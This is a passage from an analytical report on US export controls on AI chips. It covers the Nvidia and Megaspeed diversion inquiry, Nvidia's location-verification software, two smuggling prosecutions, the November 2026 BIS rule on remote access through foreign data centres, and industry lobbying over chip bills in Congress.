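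Huang's earlier denials are hard to reconcile with what he knew. His statement in May 2025 that he had seen no evidence was defensible if he meant proof. But by November, Nvidia had stopped selling to its largest customer in the region after a blocked inspection. On November 20, the day he repeated the denial, the Justice Department announced arrests over Nvidia chips sent to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying. Huang says that Nvidia never knowingly broke the rules and is only now learning about Megaspeed's affiliates.

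The date of the no-sell decision is also in dispute. The House summary of Teter's testimony puts it in October 2025, four months later than the two departments do, according to The Straits Times. Nvidia may have stopped its own sales in June and decided on a wider block in October, but it has not explained the difference. Teter also said he might not have told Nvidia's South-east Asian customers about the decision, so some of them may have kept selling Nvidia equipment to Megaspeed.

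### Teter's calls to BIS

In 2025 Singapore police questioned a senior Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, and barred her from leaving the country. According to unnamed people cited in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s top lawyer Tim Teter heads into lawmakers’ grilling on compliance*, Teter then called Kessler to ask about the American investigation and whether BIS had been involved in the police action, which it had not. It is unclear whether Teter asked Kessler to do anything. In the following weeks, BIS staff had to send requests to Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval first.

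According to the House summary, Kessler also allowed Teter to speak to the officials investigating Megaspeed. They told Teter it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an open case.

Nvidia had a legitimate reason to ask, because a supplier that suspects a customer needs to know whether to cut it off. BIS itself gave chipmakers customs data in 2024 so they could find buyers who might be supplying Russia. But this investigation concerned billions of dollars of Nvidia's own sales, which made it a likely witness and possibly a suspect. Investigators have good reason to decide for themselves what such a company learns and when.

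The restriction on BIS staff is the most serious allegation, because it could have slowed evidence gathering. It came after Teter's call, but nobody has shown that he requested it. BIS leaders were also limiting contact with companies more generally in 2025, when internal directives reportedly told licensing staff not to discuss cases informally with applicants. The known facts are consistent with either a favour to Nvidia or a broader effort by BIS leaders to centralise control. The bureau's internal messages from those weeks might show which it was.

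Jensen Huang had a relationship with Alice Huang from late 2024 until early 2026 and told neither Nvidia's board nor the government. He therefore had a conflict of interest while investigators were examining her company, Megaspeed. The relationship does not seem to have kept Megaspeed off Nvidia's no-sell list, since Nvidia stopped the sales during it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘I need to be more careful’*. Teter says he did not know about the relationship when he intervened, according to *Nvidia's top lawyer contradicts CEO Huang in interview, US lawmakers say* (2026).

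### Four agencies in favour, one against

Bessent said on November 13, 2026 that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had for months favoured listing Megaspeed. "But Commerce has the pen," he added in an interview quoted in The Straits Times' *Bessent blames US Commerce Dept over lack of export controls*. He also blamed Nvidia, asking whether it had really known its customer.

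IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer* summarises a fuller account by Axios. White House and intelligence officials had reportedly pressed Lutnick to act since autumn 2025, and in May 2026 he received a memorandum about Megaspeed and Alice Huang, whom American officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies this, and Jensen Huang says he does not believe it. Kessler reportedly told other officials that the decision was Lutnick's. Bessent reportedly confronted Lutnick in the White House Situation Room on November 5, but a Commerce spokesperson said the two men "had no such conversation".

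People familiar with the discussions told Axios that Lutnick resisted because a listing could increase trade tensions with China. According to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*, Trump similarly said of the split that one of the two men wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted a "blowup". BIS's wider record supports this explanation. BIS added 142 organisations to the Entity List in the 2025 fiscal year, but none between October 2025, the month of the trade truce, and November 23, 2026. Megaspeed was one of many companies that could have benefited from the freeze, and Nvidia did not need to ask for it.

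The truce does not explain why BIS had not listed Megaspeed in the months before October 2025, when it was still listing other companies. Investigators may not have had enough evidence, or may not have wanted to alert Megaspeed. Nvidia had little revenue at stake once it had stopped selling to Megaspeed, but a listing would have revealed that the government suspected one of Nvidia's main partners of diversion while Huang was denying any diversion and asking Trump to let him sell better chips to China. Nvidia therefore had a reason to want a delay, though no public evidence shows that it asked for one.

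BIS acted ten days after Bessent's interview, when the scandal over the relationship had made delay embarrassing. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

The listing may also be weaker than it looks. McGuire, the former export control official, points out that BIS did not attach the foreign direct product rule to it, so some chips made abroad may still reach Megaspeed legally, according to HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026). He says the listing has "zero effect", which is probably too strong. A separate BIS rule of November 16 already requires a licence to ship the most advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, unless an American company runs the data centre.

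### Checking location by signal delay

Nvidia's own answer to smuggling is software that estimates which country a chip is in. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip replies, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so:

greatest possible distance = delay × 200 ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond and has to go both ways. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer. A dishonest owner can delay the reply but cannot make the signal travel faster. The check also has to confirm the chip's identity, or another machine near the server could answer in its place.

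A slow reply proves much less. A chip just across the border in Malaysia might take 40 milliseconds to reply on a congested network, which is consistent with a location anywhere within 4,000 kilometres, including much of China. A chip that is switched off or still in its box cannot reply, although months without a reply would be a good reason to inspect the site. A chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it, so a Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia that will pass every location check.

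In August 2025 Nvidia objected to proposals for remote controls in exported chips, writing that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). This is a strong argument against a hidden switch that can disable a chip. It is weaker against a location check that customers know about and that cannot disable the chip. Such a check could still put off foreign buyers who do not want an American company or government to know where their machines are.

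Nvidia then built its own location tool, Fleet Intelligence, which was at first voluntary and did not share locations by default. By early November 2026, cloud companies in South-east Asia had to enrol to be official Nvidia partners. On November 30, the day before Huang's first interview with lawmakers, Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. They will have to use the tool to verify their chips for BIS audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*.

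Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 processors at the time of the announcement, about as many as xAI had in one data centre in 2024. Nvidia also promised physical inspections but announced no penalties for customers who refuse to cooperate, as TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out. The new requirement does not apply to American neoclouds, although Hsu's chips came from inside the United States.

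Nvidia also gained some influence over the design of any mandate by acting before Congress did. The Chip Security Act, a bill on location checks, was close to passing. If officials accept Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software as the standard, they will be using it to audit the company's own customers.

### Two smuggling cases

The Hsu case shows how an outside smuggler can deceive suppliers. The Justice Department said that Hsu and others falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would get them, and that he and his company received more than $50 million from China to help pay for the scheme. He pleaded guilty in October 2025 and faced up to ten years in prison. Two other men charged in the wider investigation were presumed innocent.

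In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say the deception came from inside the supplier. They allege that Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member, and Steven Chang, a manager in Taiwan, had a South-east Asian company order servers that were really for buyers in China. When Super Micro's compliance staff came to check in August 2025, they allegedly found thousands of non-working replicas in place of servers that had already gone to China. Prosecutors say the conspirators also used replicas to fool a Commerce Department inspector.

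The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Willy Sun, a contractor accused of arranging part of the scheme, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026. Liaw has not pleaded guilty and Chang has not appeared in court. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which says an independent review found that its current senior management did not know about the scheme, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*.

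The allegations cast doubt on physical inspections, including the ones Megaspeed cites in its defence. An inspector who only counts boxes or casings can be fooled, and BIS rarely has time to do more. Replicas would have been less likely to pass a location check, which sends a message that only the real chip can answer.

### When ignorance counts as knowledge

If a sale needs no licence, the seller is usually liable only if it knew where the goods were really going. As with the chips in Russian weapons, deliberately avoiding the facts can count as knowledge. Warren quoted the official guidance in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in June. A seller who finds a warning sign, cannot explain it and goes ahead runs "the risk of having had 'knowledge'". Deliberately avoiding the facts can also increase the penalty.

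Suppose a reseller gets an order for 1,000 AI servers, which together need about 10 megawatts of power.

- The buyer shows a lease on a suitable data centre and lets the reseller visit after delivery. If the buyer later smuggles the servers out at night, the reseller probably did not know.
- The buyer's only site has 1 megawatt of power. The reseller notices, asks no questions and ships the servers. Officials could treat this as knowledge, even if nobody mentioned China.
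- A sales manager knows that the servers are going to China and hides it from the compliance department. The manager is guilty. The company may be liable too, because American law can hold a company responsible for what employees do on its behalf.

For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must also prove that the defendant broke the law wilfully. That is much easier to prove against someone who forged documents than against a manufacturer that asked too few questions.

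The critical period for Nvidia runs from 2024, when Huang learned of the investigation, until the company stopped selling to Megaspeed. An investigation is a warning sign but not proof, and Nvidia responded by inspecting. Megaspeed's reluctance to open some boxes was a much clearer warning sign. If Nvidia stopped all sales soon afterwards, it roughly followed the guidance. If it kept selling until October 2025, or knew that resellers were still supplying Megaspeed, its position would be considerably worse.

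Nvidia says it follows the law as written and that officials are responsible for identifying suspicious buyers. It has a point, because BIS had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and could have listed it at any time. A company that refuses customers on suspicion alone may lose them to competitors and treat innocent firms unfairly. But BIS guidance also puts a duty on the seller, and the seller often learns of a problem first, as Nvidia did with the boxes.

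It is also unclear who at Nvidia was responsible for connecting these facts. Huang told lawmakers that Teter was in charge of export compliance, but Teter told them he was not. Nvidia is now looking for a chief compliance officer. Prosecutors had announced no charges against Nvidia or Megaspeed by early December 2026, and the investigation of Megaspeed was still open.

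## The 2026 rule on renting chips through foreign data centres

Chinese companies can use chips without smuggling them. A developer in Beijing can send data to a server in Malaysia, train an AI model there and download the result, while the chip stays where the seller delivered it. American rules did little to limit this remote access until November 2026, when BIS restricted it worldwide. The bureau said publicly that others had written the rule.

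### Why renting was not exporting

American export law controls the movement of goods, software and technology. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that renting out computing time fell outside its regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user. A cloud provider in Singapore could apparently rent thousands of H100s to a Chinese company without a licence, even though Nvidia needed one to sell that company a single chip.

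One comment on the 2022 chip rule had warned BIS about renting through foreign data centres. In October 2023 BIS began to require a licence for advanced chips sent to other countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. But the text did not say whether that included a Chinese company that only rented the chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres in South-east Asia grew quickly on the assumption that the rule did not cover renting.

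Some of the companies renting chips to Chinese firms were American. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel named ByteDance, TikTok's owner, as a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He also said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly Meta's worldwide capacity at the start of 2024, and that much of the new capacity was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

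In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Nobody publishes the rental contracts that could confirm these projections. Singh also cites research by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese developers built their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia is barred from selling those chips to China, so the developers must have rented them or obtained them illegally, but DePue's finding does not show which.

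Nvidia earns the same from a chip in Malaysia whether the user is Malaysian or Chinese. The share of its revenue billed to Singapore addresses rose from 8% to 22% in the years after the controls began, according to JPMorgan figures in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. Nvidia stopped publishing the figure in July 2025. A billing address does not show where a chip went or who used it, so the rise is only weak evidence of how much Chinese renters contributed.

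### The customer checks proposed in 2024

Washington first approached the problem through the cloud companies. In January 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers, mainly to catch hackers. In January 2024, the department proposed rules that would have required providers to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal did not itself limit how much computing power a Chinese company could rent.

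Cloud companies and their trade associations objected to the cost and the effect on customers' privacy. They also argued that foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States that asked fewer questions. The department had not adopted the proposal by January 2025, when Trump returned to office and revoked the Biden order behind the AI reporting requirement but left his own 2021 order in place. The companies' objections may have slowed the proposal, but the change of president explains what happened to the AI reporting requirement at least as well as the objections do.

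The objection about foreign rivals was valid, because the 2024 proposal applied only to American providers and their resellers. Coverage under the 2026 rule depends on which chips a provider uses, so the rule also applies to a Malaysian or French company that runs Nvidia servers. It doesn't cover providers that use Huawei chips, but Huawei can't yet supply enough chips for its customers in China.

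### Twelve million TPP

BIS released the rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The rule does not require a licence for the rental contract. It requires one to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the shipper knows that the centre gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The same limit covers companies from about two dozen other places, including Russia and Iran. An H100 has 15,832 TPP, so:

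- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96, and the 758th H100 exceeds the limit
- 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = 333.3, and the 334th of the newer B200s exceeds it.

That is less than half of what a single buyer could have imported each year without a licence under the abandoned Diffusion Rule, and far too little to train a leading model. Running at 40% of full speed, 757 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the size of training run at which the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights began. But they would be enough to adapt an existing model or run one for many users.

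The limit seems to apply to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. WilmerHale reads it that way, though some other law firms describe it as a limit for each company. An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer over several sites, because BIS adds up "linked data centres", meaning sites that share work over a network as if they were one. A Chinese company might still rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators, but it would struggle to train one model on all 7,000 because the chips in a training run constantly exchange data. If the company connected the sites itself, BIS might well count them as linked.

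BIS also announced a second test, which it says has applied since 2023. In its view, chips are "for" a Chinese company if that company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. Small data centres can fail this test while staying far below 12 million TPP. The examples here are invented:

| H100s in the data centre | Rented to Chinese companies | Over 12 million TPP? | Does one use more than half? |
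|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 700, to one company | No (11.1 million) | No |
| 10,000 | 1,000, to one company | Yes (15.8 million) | No |
| 2,000 | 400 each, to two companies | Yes, if added together (12.7 million) | No |
| 500 | 300, to one company | No (4.7 million) | Yes |

Only the operator in the top row clearly needs no licence. BIS will decide the others' applications case by case under the new limit, but it normally applies a presumption of denial under the older control.

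The rule does not cover chips inside the United States, because they have not been exported. National Law Review points out that a Chinese company can therefore still rent any number of them from an American data centre without breaking this rule. This gives operators with sites in Virginia or Texas an advantage over those in Johor.

### Old contracts and new uses

A control on shipments normally doesn't affect chips that have already arrived, so BIS treats a change of use as a transfer. If a Malaysian operator bought 2,000 chips for local banks and later rents 1,000 of them to Alibaba, BIS considers that the operator has transferred those 1,000 chips within Malaysia and needs permission, even though the chips haven't moved.

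Data centres that were already providing a "significant" amount of computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. A&O Shearman notes that BIS did not define "significant", but thinks it reasonable to assume that the 12-million limit applies. WilmerHale adds that BIS does not say which prohibition these operators would break by continuing without a licence. BIS threatens them only with "future export restrictions". That threat may be enough to make them comply, because a data centre that can't buy the next generation of Nvidia chips will soon lose customers of every nationality.

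WilmerHale doubts that existing law supports the whole rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over cloud access, but Congress had not passed it. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed the extra power. Suppliers could use this legal doubt in negotiations, but it would help them less in court because judicial review of export controls is limited.

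They have more reason to worry about past deals. BIS says that the "more than half" test was always part of the 2023 rule and that companies that broke it should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deals contestable, and National Law Review mocks BIS for discovering a rule that nobody had seen. A company that relied on BIS's advice about cloud services has a strong fairness argument. But a data centre that a supplier equipped entirely for one Chinese tenant was always hard to distinguish from a sale to that tenant.

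### American companies in Malaysia

The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. BIS will consider how good each country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates, and it can add countries to the list.

Companies headquartered in the United States do not need this licence. The seller only has to send BIS a monthly report, which according to National Law Review must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. If Oracle and a Malaysian cloud company each order 5,000 chips for data centres in Johor, Oracle can have its chips as soon as Nvidia delivers them, but the Malaysian company has to wait for BIS to decide on its licence, which can take months. Customers who need computing power soon would therefore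 go to Oracle.

No published document shows who asked for this exemption. American cloud companies had argued for something like it, especially Oracle in its campaign against the Diffusion Rule. Officials also had their own reason to favour it, because the United States can fine a company, question its executives and seize its records much more easily if the company is American than if it is, say, Malaysian. The Biden and Trump administrations had already preferred American operators in their plans for the Gulf and elsewhere, so officials did not need new lobbying to adopt the idea in 2026.

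The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over Asian ones in buying chips, but it does not cover renting them out. An American company in Malaysia now needs permission to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers, just as its local competitors do. Oracle and Google may therefore lose a large customer, at least outside the United States, if Patel was right about ByteDance.

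### An exception for shopping and video feeds

BIS also exempted computing power for "commercial recommender systems", which rank products, posts or videos according to what a user has bought or watched. A system that generates text, images, video or software does not qualify. The supplier must file a report with BIS identifying the customer, the amount of computing power and the checks the supplier made, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

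The Business Times reports that BIS made the exception because it believes the systems of online retailers and social media companies do not pose the same threat to national security. Chinese companies with large foreign audiences, such as ByteDance and Alibaba, clearly benefit, as do the cloud companies that serve them. The public record does not show who proposed the exception. Nvidia had passed Alibaba's and ByteDance's edits to BIS earlier in the year, but those concerned the conditions for H200 sales, and nothing connects them to this exception. Officials could have written it unprompted to avoid shutting down shopping sites for no security benefit.

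The exception may also be less useful than it seems. Katten found that BIS's introduction to the rule contradicts the rule itself by stating that operators serving recommender systems can continue for only 90 days without a licence. Katten advises companies to ask before relying on the exception.

The rule will be difficult to enforce. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the requirement that a system be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for recommendations. But an H100 that ranks videos can also train a chatbot, so a cloud company would have to monitor what its customer runs or trust the customer's description.

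### Who wrote the rule

BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff. Agencies often consult each other on export rules but do not usually say publicly that someone else wrote the text. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce under secretary, called it unprecedented and a possible sign that coordination had broken down, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips*. The rule still went out in the name of Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS.

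Commerce appears to have opposed the rule and lost. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly blamed Commerce over Megaspeed three days earlier. Trump left for Asia on the day of the release and was due to meet Xi that Thursday, so Commerce may have wanted Beijing to know whom to blame.

Other evidence suggests that Commerce did not reject the idea itself. Before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the department was completing the rule and that the rule could help it answer criticism of its record. BIS had also asked Congress for power over remote access. A 132-page document full of amendments to BIS's technical regulations would have been hard to write without BIS staff. Commerce may have objected mainly to the timing or to particular provisions.

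The dispute says little about suppliers unless Commerce's reluctance came from them. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that Nvidia and Jensen Huang had been "key drivers" of the argument for selling chips to China, and that the scandal over Huang had put that argument in question. Rush Doshi, who worked on China in Biden's National Security Council, likewise says the controversy drove the rule, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the government's official name for AI since an order by Trump in September.)

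But The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* had described a small group in the administration preparing a rule before the scandal broke. The scandal therefore explains the rule's timing better than its existence. It may also have deprived Nvidia of its chance to get the draft softened or delayed, when the company was without its chief executive and officials had reason to avoid it.

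### Nvidia's warning and its own limit

In July 2026 Nvidia said that "the proposal" could have "a material impact on our business", according to a Reuters report in The Standard. The quote comes after descriptions of both the remote access bill and the November rule, so Nvidia may have meant the bill or an early plan for the rule. If American and European buyers are waiting for the same chips, Nvidia can sell them what Malaysia no longer takes, but the loss of Chinese renters will matter much more if demand weakens.

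Nvidia also restricted its customers. By July it had cut its list of approved Asian buyers under pressure from Washington, according to a Financial Times account in finanzen.at's *Exportstreit trifft NVIDIA* (2026). In November it warned buyers that the remote access bill could expose them and Nvidia to legal action. It told partners to reserve at least 51% of their services for non-Chinese customers, Tom's Hardware reports in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*.

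Nvidia's cut-off is nearly the same as BIS's "more than half" test, so it protects the company from the charge of equipping a data centre for a Chinese tenant, but it is much looser than the new limit. An operator with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies and satisfy Nvidia, although those chips have more than six times the 12 million TPP that BIS allows without a licence. If the US government had relied on Nvidia's policy, large data centres could have kept most of their Chinese business.

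Nvidia declined to comment on the rule when BIS released it. Two weeks later it said that it was applying the rule worldwide and supported legislation to give remote access controls a firm legal basis, according to Профиль's *Nvidia объявила об усилении контроля за использованием своих чипов* (2026). Open opposition would have hurt Nvidia just before Huang's interviews with lawmakers. A clear law would also suit the company better than BIS's claim that some past deals were illegal all along.

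Cloud companies have until January 19, 2027 to comment formally. Morrison Foerster tells clients that the main points to raise are the limit and the method of adding up linked sites, so companies will probably press BIS on these. The bureau also most needs technical help on these two points, as it did with TPP in 2023.

### Malaysia, Singapore and China

In the week before the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These disclosures could help BIS check what operators tell it, since a building that draws 50 megawatts clearly contains more than a few hundred processors. Malaysia and Singapore both have good reason to cooperate, because BIS will take cooperation into account in its licensing decisions, and Commerce said it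 could respond to tolerance of evasion with import restrictions or Entity List designations.

Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", and said it went against the two countries' common understanding. The ministry promised "necessary measures" without naming any. China could again restrict rare earth exports, which worked against the Affiliates Rule. Beijing has been holding up chip imports itself, so its reaction suggests that rented chips matter more to it than imported ones. Chinese companies that rent abroad can train on Nvidia's best chips without taking sales from Huawei at home.

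The Chinese developers may look elsewhere first. Moonshot was reportedly already seeking Nvidia chips in European data centres before the rule. The five-country licence would not have stopped that, but the 12-million limit also applies in Europe if the operator knows who its customer is.

### What a cloud company can know

A cloud provider charges for computing power, so it can measure very accurately how much each account uses. It can often tell training from ordinary use, since a training run keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks. It knows much less about who benefits. If a customer rents whole servers and installs its own software, the provider may not see the model at all.

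Suppose a Singapore company with no Chinese owners rents 2,000 H100s, trains a model and gives it to a laboratory in Shanghai. The rule covers this case because it extends to customers that train models for Chinese companies. But the provider sees a Singapore name, a Singapore bank account and a long training run, as it would if the company were training the model for itself. Only the company's contract with the laboratory would show the difference, and the company has no reason to show it to the provider.

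Ownership is easier to check but still difficult. Providers have to find out whether Chinese persons directly or indirectly own or control a customer. Holland & Knight think this test covers more than formal ownership, so a founder in Shenzhen who runs a company through friends' shareholdings might count. The suspended 50% rule on affiliates counted only ownership, so anyone who supplies AI chips to a foreign data centre now has to arrange a similar or harder inquiry into the centre's customers.

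BIS will learn about remote access mainly from the companies themselves:

- sellers' records of the checks that data centres make on customers
- monthly reports on chips for American companies in the five countries
- filings on recommender systems
- applications from data centres that want to keep Chinese customers
- confessions about earlier deals.

If a data centre won't provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Texas Instruments could accept a ticked box from online buyers of its chips, but a seller of AI servers can no longer use a customer's reluctance to answer as a reason not to ask. Nvidia is also in a strong position to demand answers, because its customers can't easily get equivalent chips elsewhere.

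The presumption is less effective when a data centre lies about its tenants. A data centre that wants to keep a Chinese tenant can send the seller plausible documents about a front company, and the seller will have a good defence because it asked and received a plausible answer. The seller also wants the order, so it has little reason to look for flaws in the documents. BIS can demand to see them, but would still need to investigate the customer in Singapore or Malaysia to discover that they were false.

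## The chip bills in Congress, 2025 and 2026

BIS can restrict a chip by letter and allow it again three months later, as it did with Nvidia's H20. A law is much harder to undo, so suppliers have more at stake in Congress. Nvidia and the White House opposed a bill to put American chip buyers ahead of Chinese ones, and in December 2025 Congress left it out of the annual defence bill. A year later, congressional leaders agreed to put three other bills into the next defence bill: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment. By then Nvidia was spending more on lobbying and had tried for months to stop or soften the first two.

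### What the companies spent

Nvidia's spending on federal lobbying rose from $90,000 in 2022 to nearly $5 million in 2025, and its lobbyists from 4 to 34, according to CBS News. The Revolving Door Project, a Washington watchdog group, puts the 2025 total at $4.97 million. The 2022 figure seems to cover only the last quarter, so spending per quarter rose about 14-fold, compared with 55-fold between the two reported totals.

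Most of the 34 lobbyists probably worked for outside firms, since Nvidia (2026) named only five in its own disclosure for the first quarter of 2026. The company listed the Chip Security, AI Overwatch and Remote Access Security Acts, along with energy, competition policy and workforce training, and gave one spending total for all of these issues. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, told Jensen Huang in December 2026 that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill, but that figure was apparently the company's total for all its federal lobbying in 2025.

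Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) gives comparable figures for the summer of 2025, just before the Senate voted on that bill:

| | Lobbying, July to September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $4.4 million |
| Microsoft | $2.0 million |
| Nvidia | $1.9 million |
| AMD | $1.5 million |
| Anthropic | $1.0 million |

Amazon and Microsoft lobby on a much wider range of subjects than Nvidia and AMD, so changes in each company's lobbying spending are more informative than the totals. Nvidia tripled its spending in one quarter, and AMD raised its own by over a third. Over the whole year, Amazon and Microsoft spent slightly less than in 2024, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

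Supporters of chip export controls also spend money on lobbying. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which has asked BIS for tighter chip controls, spent $2.11 million in the third quarter of 2026, almost as much as Nvidia's $2.15 million. The comparison is rough because the two companies use different accounting methods. Anthropic's filing lists the AI Overwatch Act among many other subjects, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, told Infobae that all the money was on the side of no regulation. His claim is wrong about chip exports, though it may be close to true of AI rules in general.

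### The industry association and the $10.5 million

CBS News reports that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, helped run a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million, but does not explain what the figure covers. Nvidia's spending in 2025 and the Semiconductor Industry Association's $1.8 million total only $6.8 million. Adding what both spent in the first half of 2026 would bring the total to about $10.4 million, if the association spent as much in the second quarter as in the first. CBS may have counted this way, but that is a guess.

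The Semiconductor Industry Association (2026) disclosed lobbying on nine subjects, including taxes, visas, chemical rules and research funding, so not all of the money went towards selling chips to China. Its lobbying budget has grown much less than Nvidia's. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) reported $400,000 for one quarter of 2024, which would come to $1.6 million over a year.

A former official of the association told CBS that Teter, a board member since 2018, came to dominate the group, and that people grew frustrated because it was "echoing what Nvidia was saying". The official said Nvidia would not even let the group write that it recognised the government's security concerns. Nvidia answered that it works across the industry to comply with the rules. The association did not respond.

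The allegation is plausible, but the association's opposition to controls is weak evidence for it. The association protested the wider Huawei rule in 2020, two years before BIS restricted Nvidia's AI chips, and many of its members sell to China, so they had their own reasons to oppose controls. Better evidence would be a case in which other members wanted a milder position and Nvidia overruled them. The softened statements that the former official describes would be such a case if internal drafts confirmed this account.

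The association's political donations explain very little. Its largest recipient, Representative Michael McCaul, received $11,000 over ten years. Gregory Meeks received $2,500 and has become one of Nvidia's harshest critics in Congress.

### The GAIN AI Act

Banks and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren sponsored the bill that Nvidia defeated in 2025, the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act. It would have made chipmakers offer their powerful AI chips to American customers before selling them in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

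Suppose a chipmaker can produce a million chips in a quarter. Under the bill, it could sell 100,000 to China if American customers wanted 900,000, but none if they wanted 1.2 million. The bill would therefore have worked like a ban during a shortage and had much less effect the rest of the time.

Nvidia argued that the bill would restrict competition worldwide, and that it was unnecessary because the company would not deprive American customers of chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia scores lobbying win as US Congress rejects chip export bill*. If the second claim was true, Nvidia would have lost few sales under the bill, but it would have lost the freedom to choose its customers. Without the bill, Nvidia could favour a Chinese company that offered a higher price, or hold back supply from an American cloud company that was developing its own chips.

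Microsoft and Amazon supported the GAIN AI Act because they buy huge numbers of Nvidia's chips, and the bill would have moved them ahead of their Chinese competitors in the queue. Chip sellers and most large cloud companies had been on the same side over the Diffusion Rule, which limited what both could do abroad. The GAIN AI Act split them because it would have benefited the buyers at the sellers' expense. But cloud companies have much less reason to support limits on renting chips to Chinese customers, since some of these companies reportedly earn a lot from ByteDance.

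The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act in October 2025, and supporters tried to keep it in the final defence bill. The White House lobbied against it, and negotiators left it out in early December. Huang met Trump and Republican senators on December 3 and called the omission "wise". He also said the bill was "even more detrimental to the United States" than the Diffusion Rule.

The White House's opposition is the more direct explanation. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) attributes the removal to it, and the Republicans who led both chambers had good reason to avoid a fight with their president. Lobbying spending does not explain the result well. Amazon and Microsoft together outspent Nvidia and AMD by almost two to one in the summer of 2025, but lost. Nvidia tripled its spending that summer and still did not stop the bill in the Senate. It then spent less, $1.44 million, in the quarter when it won,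 according to Quiver Quantitative.

But the White House may have opposed the bill partly because of Nvidia. Huang had been making his case to Trump for months, and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, agreed with much of it. Nvidia probably could not have removed the bill without the White House, and its access there probably mattered more than its lobbyists in Congress.

A month later, BIS adopted part of the GAIN AI Act by making H200 licences conditional on sales to China not delaying American orders. The president can have that condition removed, whereas only Congress could have repealed the act had it passed.

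### What the bills of 2026 would change

| | What it would do | Who would lose discretion | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bar sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and other countries of concern, and limit remote access to them | The president and the Commerce Department | Leaders have agreed to put it in the defence bill |
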